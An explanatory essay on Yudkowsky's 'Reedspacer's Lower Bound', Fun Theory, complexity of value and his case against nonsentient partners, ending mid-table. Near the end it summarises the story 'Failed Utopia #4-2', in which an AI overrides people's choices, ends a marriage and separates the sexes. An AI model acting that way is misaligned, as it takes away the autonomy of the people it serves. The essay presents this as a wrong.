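# Reedspacer's Lower Bound: the catgirl volcano lair as a floor for utopia

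## What is Reedspacer's Lower Bound, and where does it come from?

Reedspacer's Lower Bound is a test for visions of an ideal future. If a proposed future would be less fun than living in a volcano lair with catgirls, the rule is to choose the lair instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about advanced artificial intelligence, introduced the name "Reedspacer's Lower Bound" in a blog post called *Interpersonal Entanglement* on 20 January 2009. The idea came from a user with the handle "reedspacer" on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early system of online chat rooms. The user had written that "living in your volcano lair with catgirls" would probably mean a far higher standard of living for most people. Yudkowsky quoted that one line without giving its date or the name of the channel. Almost nothing is on record about reedspacer beyond the handle.

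Yudkowsky changed the remark when he adopted it. Reedspacer had compared the lair with the way most people live now, which is a point about poverty as much as a joke. Yudkowsky compared it with other people's plans for the future, which makes it a lower bound. In mathematics, a lower bound is a value that a quantity cannot fall below. Here it is the minimum that a proposal must reach to be worth considering. Reaching that minimum does not make a future good. Yudkowsky did not think the lair itself was good, and he spent most of the post arguing against the catgirls.

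### The volcano lair

In films, the volcano lair is the standard luxury home of a villain with a private army and a doomsday weapon. The best-known example is the rocket base inside a hollow volcano in the 1967 James Bond film *You Only Live Twice*. Reedspacer's joke uses the lair only as a luxury home, with no crimes involved.

The volcano lair stands for whatever a person would find wonderful about such a place, with the inconveniences removed. About eighty comments into the discussion under *Interpersonal Entanglement*, one reader pointed out that nobody had yet complained about the lair, which sounded dark, cramped and hellish. Another answered that you would get an "optimized meme-volcano lair" rather than a real volcano with its gases and lava. It would be roomy, well lit, mostly safe, and dramatic only when drama improves the story.

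A different commenter thought the villain fantasy appealed mostly because other people don't have a lair, and that a lair would be dull if everybody got one. Yudkowsky replied that the wish to be better off than others is one of the few parts of human nature he would seriously consider removing altogether. Failing that, he suggested, a future society could supply human-shaped things of lower status that are not people, so that everyone would feel they belonged to the elite. He was unsure that this would work. Other readers doubted that the appeal depended on envy at all. One cited the game *Minecraft*, where large numbers of players enjoy building extravagant lairs even though everyone else can do the same.

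### Catgirls, and what "nonsentient" means

A catgirl is a stock character in anime (Japanese animation), a girl or young woman who is human except for cat ears and usually a tail. Fictional catgirls have minds and personalities like any other character, but Yudkowsky used the word more narrowly, for a made-to-order romantic or sexual partner who is not a person. The partner could be of any sex, and he also wrote of catboys and catpeople. The word was already a running joke of his. He had offered donors a free catgirl or catboy "after the Singularity", the point after which intelligence greater than human reshapes the world.

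One reader immediately objected to the word "catgirl", saying that catgirls are as sentient as Captain Picard of *Star Trek* and that Yudkowsky meant "fembot". Yudkowsky agreed that most catgirls in fiction are sentient, but he kept the word because the friend whose fantasy had first alarmed him talked about catgirls, and because the robots of 2009 were nothing like what he had in mind. He apologised to the spirit of C'Mell, the cat-derived heroine of Cordwainer Smith's science fiction, for giving the term a second meaning.

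Philosophers generally call a creature sentient if it can feel anything, so a mouse counts and perhaps an insect does. Yudkowsky used "nonsentient" differently, to describe a partner that is not a person and has no experiences. A creature can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In a later exchange in the comments, one participant had been picturing an improved inflatable doll. When others explained that "nonsentient" here meant "not a person", he began to picture a companion about as intelligent as a pet dog, which is not a person on most accounts but certainly has feelings. Yudkowsky's own replies suggest a partner without feelings. He described someone in love with a catgirl as sympathising with a thing that has no actual feelings, and he worried that nobody in the lair would be real except its owner.

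Yudkowsky set aside two related cases. The first is creating sentient beings to staff a lair. They would be people brought into existence to serve, and he said only that this raises a whole separate class of objections. The second is existing humans choosing to take on a feline form, which he thought hardly different from wearing lingerie. A reader later asked what separates these cases morally if the manufactured catgirls are fully sentient and want to serve, and the humans who remodel themselves want exactly the same thing. The reader was told that there probably is a difference, but not what it is, and was not satisfied. The question is a good one, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns only partners who are not people.

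### The blog and the Fun Theory Sequence

The post first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about human reasoning and its errors. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were its main writers from its launch in November 2006, according to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. In early March 2009, about six weeks after the catgirl post, Yudkowsky founded the community site LessWrong and started it with his old *Overcoming Bias* posts. He and the site's readers arranged them by theme into "sequences" to be read in order.

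*Interpersonal Entanglement* belongs to the Fun Theory Sequence. The opening post, *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, was published on 17 December 2008, according to *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a thread from LessWrong readers' later group reread of the old posts. The guide to the sequence followed on 25 January 2009, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The posts in between covered challenge, novelty, boredom, sympathy and the trouble with being offered too many choices. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts.

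Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a future worth living in once ordinary needs are met. He had serious reasons for studying this, which LessWrong's reference page *Fun Theory* quotes, though some of the questions sound flippant ("Are we having fun yet?"). George Orwell had complained that authors cannot seem to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky saw this as a practical problem, because people who can't picture a future they would enjoy have little reason to work for one. Critics also used the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending human life, and answering them requires saying what people would do with the time.

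Yudkowsky also aimed Fun Theory at theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. One common explanation is that hardship gives people freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky accepts that these are good, but argues that the actual world falls well short of what a benevolent designer would have made to provide them. This argument only works for someone who has some idea of what the better design would be, which Fun Theory was meant to supply.

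Yudkowsky called a future that passes such scrutiny a eutopia, meaning one that is really good to live in, as opposed to a utopia that only sounds good. He remarked that his post could have been titled "Why Fun Theorists Don't Believe In Catgirls", an allusion to Orwell's essay on the subject, *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*.

Yudkowsky (2002) had already taken up the project before the blog, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, which asked whether a being with unlimited time and the power to rewrite its own mind must end up either bored or artificially blissful. He answered by defining at least one kind of fun that never runs out, which is solving a complex, unfamiliar problem that breaks down into smaller problems, with feelings attached to progress at every level. A smarter mind tires of any given puzzle sooner, but Yudkowsky argued that the number of puzzles open to it grows faster than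 its intelligence. He based this on the step from apes to humans, and admitted that he had no mathematical version of the claim. A single comparison is thin evidence, but he needed only to show that one inexhaustible form of fun is conceivable, and the comparison gives some support for that.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky made an argument that he repeated in nearly the same terms seven years later, when he objected to the catgirl lair. He wrote that a future engineer could take the emotional machinery that makes sex pleasurable and attach it to solving a Rubik's Cube. He thought this would be a bad trade, because the cube is probably less complex than sex and is a one-player game. He preferred to enlarge the social emotions, with ever more complicated games among many players.

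### Complexity of value, hedonism and wireheading

Three ideas run through the sequence, and the argument over the lair depends on all of them.

Complexity of value is the thesis that what people care about cannot be reduced to one simple good such as pleasure. LessWrong lists beauty, love, company, learning and challenge, alongside pleasure, as parts of a fulfilled life, and calls it a common mistake to propose maximising only one of them. People might decide on reflection that they would be better off without some of their drives, such as bloodlust, but they can only judge this by the values they already have.

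The claim that people value many things is usually paired with a stronger one, that a future missing just one major value, almost regardless of which, would turn out very badly. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that a life rich in most of those things can do without one. Yudkowsky held the stronger view, and much of his case against the catgirls depends on it.

In philosophy, hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. A hedonist can prize friendship and knowledge, but only as sources of pleasure or protection against pain. A hedonist would therefore judge the lair by how it feels to live there, and it is not obvious why a companion that isn't conscious would be a defect if the owner is just as happy. Fun Theory assumes instead that some things people want are worth having for more than the feelings they produce.

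Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the activities that normally cause it. The "wires" are electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea in the 2002 essay by ranking what a person with an uploaded mind might do about the pleasures of eating. They could eat a million bags of virtual crisps without gaining weight, which he called very unenlightened. Eating every possible good meal was slightly better, though the meals would eventually run out. Bolder people could connect the appetite for food to a new sense. The lowest-ranked options were to switch on the sensation of good taste with nothing to taste, or to skip taste as well and stimulate the pleasure centre directly.

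The lair's owner still does things and gets pleasure from doing them, so life there is not wireheading in this sense. Readers of the 2009 post quickly noticed a resemblance, though, and one asked whether catgirls were just a special case of the "permanent orgasm implant". Another replied by distinguishing technologies that control what reaches the senses, such as virtual reality, from those that bypass the senses and alter the brain. Catgirls belong in the first group. How much the difference matters depends on what is wrong with wireheading, and hedonists and their critics disagree about that.

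### How far the name travelled

The post has 167 comments on GreaterWrong, which also lists 14 later posts and 30 comments elsewhere that link to it, dated from January 2009 to December 2025. The linking pages discuss subjects as varied as population ethics, polyamory, the online game *EverQuest*, and positive visions of AI. One link, from August 2023, appears in a discussion of whether unregulated AI romantic partners will harm society.

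The phrase "Reedspacer's Lower Bound" spread much less. It appears in none of those 44 titles and is hardly used outside the post where Yudkowsky coined it. Even commenters on that post mostly ignored the test and argued about sex, dating and whether the catgirls would be so bad.

Yudkowsky dropped the name six days later, when he condensed the whole sequence into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for writers and futurists that mentions neither the volcano nor the lower bound. The entries drawn from *Interpersonal Entanglement* keep the point that other minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, and they warn against handing out "artificially perfect sexual/romantic partners". They also keep his suggestion that small changes to what men and women want could ease the mismatch between them.

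## How does the test work, and which utopias does it rule out?

Yudkowsky said that his test "rules out a surprising number of proposals". That claim doesn't follow from reedspacer's remark, which compared the lair only with how most people live now.

Reedspacer could be right even if Yudkowsky is wrong. Suppose most lives today score 3 out of 10 for fun and the lair scores 6. If every utopia ever written scores 9, the lair rules out none of them. We have to examine the utopias to find out how many fail. Reedspacer's remark does help show how high a standard the lair sets, because if the lair is far better than ordinary life, a proposal can improve greatly on the present and still fall short.

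### Is the lair better than how most people live now?

In material terms it almost certainly is. Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality* uses World Bank figures to put the global median income in 2026 at $290 a month, a little under $10 a day. In October 2026 Our World in Data reported that around 80% of people live on less than $30 a day, which is roughly the poverty line in rich countries.

According to Our World in Data's *Incomes across the distribution* (2026), these low figures already account for lower living costs in poor countries, such as cheap food and rent. A dollar in the data means what a dollar would have bought in the United States in 2021. The figures also include the food that families grow for themselves. The 2026 number is partly a projection, since countries run their surveys in different years and the World Bank uses growth estimates to bring them up to date. The projection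 would have to be very far off to change the conclusion, because neither $10 nor $30 a day is enough to keep a private mountain heated, lit and stocked.

Income is only part of what makes a life enjoyable. Someone living on $10 a day may have a family they wouldn't swap for any lair, and income surveys can't show whether the swap would make them happier. But reedspacer wrote about the "standard of living", and the remark is correct about that.

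### The rule and its assumptions

Let P be a proposed future and L the lair, and let F(P) and F(L) stand for how much fun each would be to live in. The rule is then:

> If F(P) < F(L), and L is no harder to bring about than P, prefer L to P.

Yudkowsky explicitly compared only how fun the futures would be. But his advice makes no sense without an implicit condition about difficulty, because a dull but achievable future may be worth more than a delightful one that is impossible to achieve.

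The condition is easy to grant for futures set after the Singularity, since a civilisation that can copy human minds into computers can presumably build volcano lairs too. It fails for ordinary politics because nobody today can supply eight billion lairs, so the test doesn't count against a campaign for a four-day week or the eradication of malaria. The rule is mainly for people who design futures with very few practical limits.

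Reaching the floor only keeps a proposal under consideration. Yudkowsky had many further requirements. In *31 Laws of Fun* he criticised the Culture, Iain Banks's fictional civilisation, because its human citizens share their world with vastly superior minds, and most people don't like being overshadowed. The Culture might be far more fun than a lair and still have that fault. If a proposal fails the test, the lair isn't necessarily the best future available, since some other future could be better than both.

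Yudkowsky specified catpeople "of the appropriate gender", so the lair is tailored to whoever lives in it, and two people could easily disagree about whether the same utopia beats their own lair. He didn't say whose judgment counts if they do. He also assumed that fun is the thing to measure, which many philosophers would dispute.

In an invented example of these assumptions, a judge scores a typical day in the lair and in three other futures from 0 to 10. The judge gives the lair a 6. The other three futures are all as easy to build as the lair.

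| Future | A typical day | Fun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Garden Suburb | Everyone is healthy, comfortable and polite. There is a lecture after lunch. | 4 | Fails: choose the lair |
| The Shipyard | People design ships with their friends, race them against rivals and sometimes sink. | 8 | Passes |
| The Carnival | Guests go to superb parties. Staff who can never leave clean up afterwards. | 7 | Passes |

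The Garden Suburb fails the test even though most people alive today would be much better off there. The Carnival passes even though it is monstrous, because the judge imagined living there as a guest and gave it a 7. If the judge had imagined living there as a cleaner, the Carnival would have scored a 1 and failed.

The Suburb's failure is not final either, because a judge who loves lectures might give it a 7. The rule also gives no reason to abandon the Suburb if people could build it in fifty years while the lair would take five hundred.

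### Why do famous utopias fail?

Yudkowsky thought the lair would be more fun than the Christian Heaven or the "upload societies" of Greg Egan, an Australian science fiction writer whose characters live as software. He didn't defend either comparison in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, but elsewhere in the sequence he gave two reasons why imagined utopias go wrong, using Heaven as his example for both.

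One problem is that writers picture the moment when someone first hears the good news. A tired and hungry peasant would be delighted to learn that the streets are gold and that nobody has to work again. *31 Laws of Fun* points out that two months later, life there might not be so much fun. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a typical day for someone who has already settled in. The summary in *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* suggests a day ten years on.

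Authors also fill their utopias with things they think people ought to enjoy. Singing hymns forever doesn't sound fun, but believers are supposed to enjoy worship, so none of them can say so.

The lair does well on this second count, which may be why it makes a useful yardstick. Nobody thinks they *ought* to want a volcano full of catgirls, so people who say they want one probably do. The lair is more vulnerable to the good-news problem, because Reedspacer's remark is itself a piece of good news. A fair test would also score the lair on an ordinary day in its tenth year. Yudkowsky recognised this bias in a friend's fantasy about catgirls, but he didn't lower the floor to account for it.

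George Orwell had made much the same diagnosis in an essay that Yudkowsky knew as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works* lists it as *Can Socialists be Happy?* Orwell published it under the pseudonym John Freeman (1943) in *Tribune*, the left-wing weekly where he was literary editor. He began with the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who seem happy because for once they have enough to eat and because Christmas comes only once a year. Orwell suspected that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except as a contrast with something worse. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. Overworked peasants, for example, imagined a Heaven of endless rest, but rest loses its appeal when there is no longer any work to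 contrast it with.

Orwell gave several examples of unappealing utopias. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell agreed that everyone wants to be rid of those things, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in the result. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* gave him an impression of "watery melancholy". Even Jonathan Swift, who wrote so well about human wickedness, could only come up with a society of sensible horses who choose their mates on eugenic principles and seem rather glad to die.

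This is good evidence that utopias put readers off, but not that readers would prefer the lair. Orwell probably wouldn't have, since he criticized paradises of pure pleasure just as harshly. Voltaire had written of a king and his mistress who spend their days feasting, drinking, hunting and making love, which is very close to life in the lair, and Orwell thought anyone would be sick of it within a few weeks. If he was right, the floor is quite low. A future that falls below it must be dismal, but fewer futures will fail the test than Yudkowsky supposed.

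Orwell and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from the failures. Orwell concluded that socialists should stop trying to describe the perfect society. Their real aim was human brotherhood, he wrote, and happiness had so far only been a by-product. Yudkowsky thought that writers could learn to describe it better. But if happiness depends on contrast, imagining a typical day in utopia won't help much, because a typical day has nothing to contrast with. The best answer in *31 Laws of Fun* is probably the requirement that each person's life should keep getting better, so that people could contrast their lives now with last year.

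### Is the Heaven of hymns a caricature?

LessWrong's reference page on Fun Theory quotes Orwell on Heaven and concludes that nobody would want to live in a future of constant peace and rest. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* objected that this Heaven isn't the one in the Bible. The commenter had spent two years at a fundamentalist Bible college and was now agnostic. They didn't want to defend Heaven, but thought critics should know what they were criticising.

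By this account, the only substantial description of heaven is in the last two chapters of Revelation. One passage promises an end to death, mourning and pain. The other describes a city of gold and jewels, which nearly all theologians read as symbolic, with the gold representing the purity of the inhabitants and the gemstones matching those that stood for the twelve tribes of Israel on the high priest's breastplate. The hymns come from an earlier chapter, during the apocalypse, and nothing there suggests that anyone sings for ever. The commenter also couldn't recall a promise that people would never work again, only one of rest for the weary.

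Another reader replied that "Christian Heaven" normally means Heaven as Christians today understand it, and that the hymns must be part of that picture or we wouldn't all have heard of them. A third thought most believers would reject the hymn-singing version and say that the real Heaven is beyond mortal comprehension.

The reply about popular belief is partly right. Many people do believe in a Heaven of hymns and gold, and it probably fails the test. But the test can't be applied to a Heaven beyond comprehension, because there is no typical day to score. Other versions might pass. In a comment on *Interpersonal Entanglement*, one reader complained that Yudkowsky wrote as if there were only one Christian Heaven. This reader's own version involved being with God and probably with other people, and the comment also mentioned a Spiritualist principle of continuous development for every soul.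 Fun Theory recommends both company and growth.

Even the verdict on hymns depends on who is judging. Another LessWrong reader knew plenty of people, many of them atheists, who enjoy singing them. In a more extreme example from the discussion of *31 Laws of Fun*, someone joked about sending the saved and the damned to the same fiery pit and altering the saved to like it. The reply was that this is more or less Eastern Orthodox doctrine, in which everybody goes to Heaven but only those who love God enjoy it. The Orthodox might dispute that summary, but the same place could be well above the floor for some residents and far below it for others.

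### Egan's upload societies

The case against Egan's societies is weaker. Yudkowsky didn't say which book he had in mind, but the 1997 novel *Diaspora* is a good example. Most of its characters live as software in communities called polises, each with its own simulated environment. In Konishi, a polis that produces mathematicians, citizens can see and speak but not touch. Their bodies pass through one another because they regard physical contact as a kind of coercion. Someone who values touch might understandably prefer the volcano lair.

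But nobody has to stay in Konishi. A citizen can move to Carter-Zimmerman, a polis of physicists with a much more realistic simulated world, or take a robot body and live in the physical world. Someone who wanted a simulated volcano lair could presumably have one. If so, the society as a whole offers everything the lair does and much more, so it's hard to see how it could be less fun. Yudkowsky might have disagreed, because he believed that extra options can make life worse, but he would have needed to explain which of Egan's options make it worse.

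### Is the lair itself as much fun as it sounds?

Some readers of *Interpersonal Entanglement* criticized the use of the lair as a standard. One suspected that a lair is fun only when other people lack one. If so, a lair might score 8 when only one person has one, but 4 when everybody does. The test should use the lower score because it compares futures for everyone.

Yudkowsky is willing to remove the desire for status altogether, which is surprising because he advised futurists to change the environment before altering anyone's mind. His fallback is lower-status things that aren't people. One reader would have been shocked if the brain bothered to compete with them, and asked why anyone should want to stimulate that instinct at all. Others defended the instinct. One thought that envy of those above us is closely tied to our concern for equality, and another credited the drive for status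 with all of civilisation.

*31 Laws of Fun* points to a gentler option than surgery or servants: smaller circles of comparison might satisfy the desire for status. Our ancestors lived in bands of about 50, where most people had some chance of being the best at something, whereas people now compare themselves with the richest and prettiest of billions. Some people may not need to be envied at all. One reader remembered inventing spectacular houses with his father, for the neighbours as well as themselves, and thought a street full of them would have been far better than having the only one.

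Saying that the lair is idealised answers objections about the discomforts of a real volcano. One reader compared it to the pirate ride at Disneyland, with a few dark passages and boiling soft drink for lava. Another idealised the catgirls too, saying they would be annoying only when it was cute.

But if we imagine the lair without the poisonous gas, we should also imagine Heaven without the boring hymns. Yudkowsky compared an idealised lair with Heaven at its most tedious, and some of the "surprising number" of failures may come from that mismatch. A fair comparison would improve both futures in the same way before scoring them.

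### A lower bound on what people can achieve

The "coarse-grained VR utopia", a later thought experiment on LessWrong, was also offered as a lower bound, but for a different purpose. Its author worried that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Telling such an AI what people want is difficult, partly because people think about things like houses and friends, while the AI would act on the universe in fine physical detail. So the author imagined a virtual world that works the way people intuitively think the world works. It would consist of simple shapes and textures, like a video game, with hand-written rules for how objects interact. Ordinary human brains outside the simulation would control the characters.

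People would first design a version they were willing to live in. They would then give a powerful AI the goal of making all conscious experience in the universe match the design, with no hidden suffering anywhere else. The author admitted that this would require solving the problem of consciousness and would leave little room for science or for people to modify themselves.

The VR plan sets a lower bound on what humanity can achieve. If it works, people can get at least this much and have no reason to settle for anything worse. Yudkowsky's bound is on what is worth proposing. He assumed that the lair was possible and cared about whether it was more fun than the alternatives. The VR plan only has to produce a world that is pretty good for most people, and the question is whether anyone could actually get it. Yudkowsky's rule also depends on feasibility, because the lair is a reason to reject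 a duller future only if people could really have the lair.

One commenter said a future would count as a utopia only if it went beyond a pleasant simulation and let them become smarter, work out hard ethical questions and act on the answers. Anything less, they said, might be a disaster compared with what the universe could have held. Another said it was easy to describe a virtual world that *you* would agree to live in, but hard to describe one that everybody would. The author agreed, and added that giving people separate utopias wouldn't fully solve this, because many of them would object to each other's. Private volcano lairs would have the same problem if people disapproved of what went on in each other's lairs.

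## Why did Yudkowsky argue against the catgirls?

Yudkowsky disapproved of what would go on in the lair too. He had no complaint about the volcano or the sex. His worry, in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, was that people would stop having other people as lovers. The argument goes like this:

1. Romance is about as complicated as anything people do, because it involves another mind and sympathy with that mind.
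2. A nonsentient partner attaches the pleasure of romance to something simpler.
3. People then lose the most complicated thing they enjoy, so the peak complexity of human life falls.
4. Losing even one major value could leave human life sterile, so this loss is dangerous.

Yudkowsky argued for the claim about romance in the post, and for the claim about sterility mostly in other posts. He only asserted that a nonsentient partner must be simpler. The fall in peak complexity follows from the other claims if romance really is the peak.

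### Is anything as complicated as romance?

Yudkowsky's main reason was that relationships involve brains, which he considered the most complicated things around. He thought people overlook this complexity because the brain handles social tasks unconsciously, so calculus feels complicated and love doesn't. Love also combines skills that people otherwise use separately, such as being kind to friends, bargaining with allies and outwitting enemies.

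Lovers also sympathise with each other. In *Sympathetic Minds*, published the day before, Yudkowsky distinguished empathy, which is predicting what people will do by using your own brain as a model of theirs, from sympathy, which is feeling some of what they feel, so that you smile when they smile. A machine could manage without either. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has to deal with humans to get them. It would treat a person as a device and work out how to get the behaviour it needs. Two people in love can't treat each other like that, because each one's mood keeps changing the other's.

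He based this partly on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Scientists dispute how much these cells have to do with human sympathy, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because people know from experience that they feel sympathy, for example when they watch a friend get bad news.

Some readers thought parenting and politics were more complicated than romance. Another said they found little mysterious in their own relationship but often felt helpless with friends, strangers and co-workers. If they are right, catgirls would not remove the most complicated part of people's lives. Yudkowsky could still say that people would lose something very complicated, which is a weaker claim but probably true.

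### Does a nonsentient partner have to be simpler?

One reader pointed out that a thing without feelings can be very demanding, giving the example of a chess computer. Yudkowsky replied that if the owner sympathises with the catgirl, he is either fooling himself into believing she is a person or changing what he cares about, and that if he doesn't sympathise, he misses what lovers have now and any stronger bonds the future might offer, such as telepathy.

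This argument is better than the original, but it is hardly about complexity any more. The problem is now that the catgirl, however clever, isn't conscious and so can't love her owner back.

### Can losing one value ruin everything?

In the catgirl post, Yudkowsky said that human life could easily collapse into "sterile simplicity". One reader replied that sterile often means clean and safe, and asked what was wrong with that. Another reader explained that Yudkowsky meant barren.

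He argued this more fully nine days later in *Value is Fragile*, where he imagined minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay its best experience forever. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings were about anything real might feel that it had found the perfect lover without having found anyone. And a mind that placed no value on experience might make wonderful discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

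These examples show that some losses would be disastrous. Yudkowsky admitted that others would not be, and said that the full defence relied on about three-quarters of his blog posts, which he wasn't going to repeat. He would therefore have to show that love between real people is one of the values we can't do without. The example of the imaginary lover is the most similar to the catgirl case, because the owner of a catgirl also feels love without a real person to love. But the owner might still make real discoveries and have real friends.

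Whether Yudkowsky's alarm is justified depends largely on how different goods combine. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) discusses the idea that value is a product of factors when explaining why eutopia is fragile. Suppose a good life has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and the lair gets full marks for nine of them and 0 for love. If we average the scores, the lair gets 0.9. If we multiply them, it gets 0. Yudkowsky didn't argue for either method, but his alarm makes sense if love multiplies the value of everything else and looks exaggerated if love is one good thing among many.

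### The friend who would edit out his boredom

Yudkowsky first saw catgirls as a threat when a friend said he wanted to spend a million years having sex with them after the Singularity. Yudkowsky objected that the friend would get bored. The friend replied that he would just modify his brain to prevent that, and Yudkowsky, by his own account, screamed.

A couple of years later, the friend said he had matured and no longer wanted this. Yudkowsky laughed at him for dropping a million-year plan after two years, before he had met any catgirls. Yudkowsky attributed the original wish partly to scope insensitivity, our failure to feel the difference between large numbers and enormous ones.

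One reader complained that the scream was a frightened response and not an argument. Yudkowsky had made his arguments in two earlier posts. In *Complex Novelty*, from December 2008, he discussed Peer, a character in Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and has modified his own mind to love carving table legs. Peer has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier, he proved new results in mathematics, wrote over three hundred comic operas and studied the human brain for 67 years. Each pursuit absorbed him completely at the time.

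Yudkowsky found this passage "utterly horrifying". He could imagine carving one table leg, if there was something to learn from it, but the 162,329th teaches Peer nothing new. He thought a mind that changes so little scarcely experiences time. If Peer can make himself love table legs, he might as well make himself love noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms. Once people can adjust their interests to fit whatever they are doing, they have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

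Yudkowsky took the passage to mean that Peer had run out of better things to do. A commenter disagreed, and the novel supports that objection. A program called his exoself gives Peer new vocations at random intervals, so the table legs happened to come after the mathematics. Another commenter wondered why Yudkowsky would stop at one leg instead of carving four and making a table. That's a fair point, since people enjoy many things that teach them nothing.

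*In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky published two days before the catgirl post, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thought the future would lose most of its value if any one of them disappeared. He used "boredom" to mean the desire for a steady supply of new things to learn. He thought it should apply to intermediate activities, like playing the same level of a video game for ever, but not to breathing, which we can't avoid repeating, or to thinking in general, which can take endless forms.

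Yudkowsky believed that people want novelty for its own sake, and that intelligence alone wouldn't replace this desire. The paperclip AI would look for better methods only while searching was useful, and would then use the best one over and over. After his edit, the friend would similarly have no reason to try anything except the best thing he had found so far, and he would never feel that anything was missing.

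Robin Hanson suspected that this was Yudkowsky's idea of boredom rather than most people's. He said plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and they want a new car for the status rather than for what it teaches them. Another commenter answered that even these people's lives vary much more than a repeated video game. Both may be right, because people seem to need some variety, but it doesn't have to be educational.

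*Against Against Boredom*, a later LessWrong post, responded to someone who had imagined editing boredom out of human life. It objected that this would improve people's feelings but not their well-being. Someone replied in the discussion that nobody needs the edit, because you can prevent boredom by filling the world with interesting things. The friend could also have prevented boredom, by planning to leave the lair when he got tired of it.

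### Would men and women drift apart?

Yudkowsky thought catgirls would be tempting because the sexes are badly matched, which he attributed to evolution. A woman has to invest at least nine months in a child and always knows it is hers, while a man may invest only a few minutes and can't be sure the child is his. Pressures like these shaped what each sex wants, but not for the purpose of making the other happy. For example, he said that graphs of how often men and women want sex wouldn't line up.

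As evidence, Yudkowsky guessed that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than straight ones. He reported that a quick web search seemed to support this, but didn't name a study. One reader suggested that same-sex couples are freer to invent their own way of living together, and that social pressure may deter them from becoming couples unless they are especially keen. Either could make them happier even if men and women were perfectly matched.

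Yudkowsky feared that ideal partners would let everyone avoid the problem. Men might take one side of the galaxy and women the other, and never have anything to do with each other again. He found this "kind of sad". This separation also seems unlikely, because men and women are friends, colleagues and relatives as well as lovers, and an ideal partner wouldn't replace those other relationships.

Yudkowsky preferred changing people slightly to giving them made-to-order partners. He was willing to bet that a few psychological nudges to both sexes could solve 90% of the needless frustrations of relationships for large parts of the population. In the comments, he imagined the two sexes negotiating these changes. Both would agree that men should get better at reading women's minds. In return, men would ask to close the gap in sex drive more by raising women's than by lowering their own.

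These nudges are also brain modifications, and one reader accused Yudkowsky of allowing them only for purposes he approved of. But the friend wanted to remove boredom completely, while the nudges would make some desires stronger or weaker and leave people with real partners. A reader also asked the harder question of what would happen to anyone who refused to be nudged, which Yudkowsky hadn't explained.

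He condensed all this into laws 21 and 22 of *31 Laws of Fun*, where he added that life in eutopia shouldn't always be easy, but shouldn't be pointlessly frustrating either.

At the end of the catgirl post, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he could see. He conceded that he couldn't argue this wish should bind people who didn't share it, so his reasons against wanting a catgirl were not a case for banning them.

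### What if the ideal partner is a person?

The next day Yudkowsky published a short story, *Failed Utopia #4-2*, in which an AI does separate the sexes. Its programmer wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, one of which was never to tamper with anyone's mind.

Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up in a stone cell with the most beautiful woman he has ever met. The AI appears as a withered old figure and explains that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy unless someone alters their minds, which it won't do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created ideal partners for both. It has also stopped people from ageing and killing each other. It knows that Stephen would never choose to leave his wife, but it has ended his marriage because he will be happier. A precaution forces the AI to die once 90% of humanity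 has asked it to, which happens almost at once, but the new world stays as it is, and Stephen walks outside and vomits.

The precaution about minds ruled out the small nudges Yudkowsky had recommended the day before, which left the AI with the separation he had feared.

The woman in the cell is not a catgirl in Yudkowsky's sense, because she is conscious and has feelings. Stephen could love her and she could love him back, so the complexity argument gives him no reason to refuse her. The AI did wrong by breaking up a loving marriage and taking away his choice. Law 13 of *31 Laws of Fun* covers this, since it requires that people make their own destinies and not become the pawns of more powerful beings. The woman has a grievance too, because the AI made her five minutes earlier to please a stranger who is horrified to see her.

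Many readers thought this world sounded good, and one called it an "epic improvement" on the present. Yudkowsky found their reaction a bit shocking. He suspected them of disagreeing for the sake of it, and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. But he also said that he would probably press a button to swap our world for this one, because people are dying now and the swap would give humanity more time to build a better AI. The readers were mostly comparing Mars with life today, as reedspacer had done with the lair, while Yudkowsky was comparing it with what a well-designed AI could have achieved.

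Another reader objected to how the story treats women. The reader wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about "my friends who are girls". Stephen never mentions a female colleague, a woman he plays board games with or anyone on a hockey team, which leaves the impression that women exist only for sex and romance. Someone replied that the AI is supposed to get things wrong and doesn't speak for Yudkowsky. The story also covers only about ten minutes, during which Stephen is in shock, and more characters would distract from his grief.

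The reply works for the AI but less well for Stephen. The AI tells him he won't see his daughter Lisa for a long time either, and he never mentions her.

### What happens to the floor?

If Yudkowsky was right about catgirls, the lair can be a lot of fun and still be a bad future. Suppose the judge who scored the invented futures for fun agrees with him, and now also scores them for overall value, which includes love, freedom and how everybody is treated as well as fun. The judge rejects any future that scores less than 5 for overall value.

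| Future | Fun | Overall value | Reason for the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lair | 6 | 3 | The owner has no real company. |
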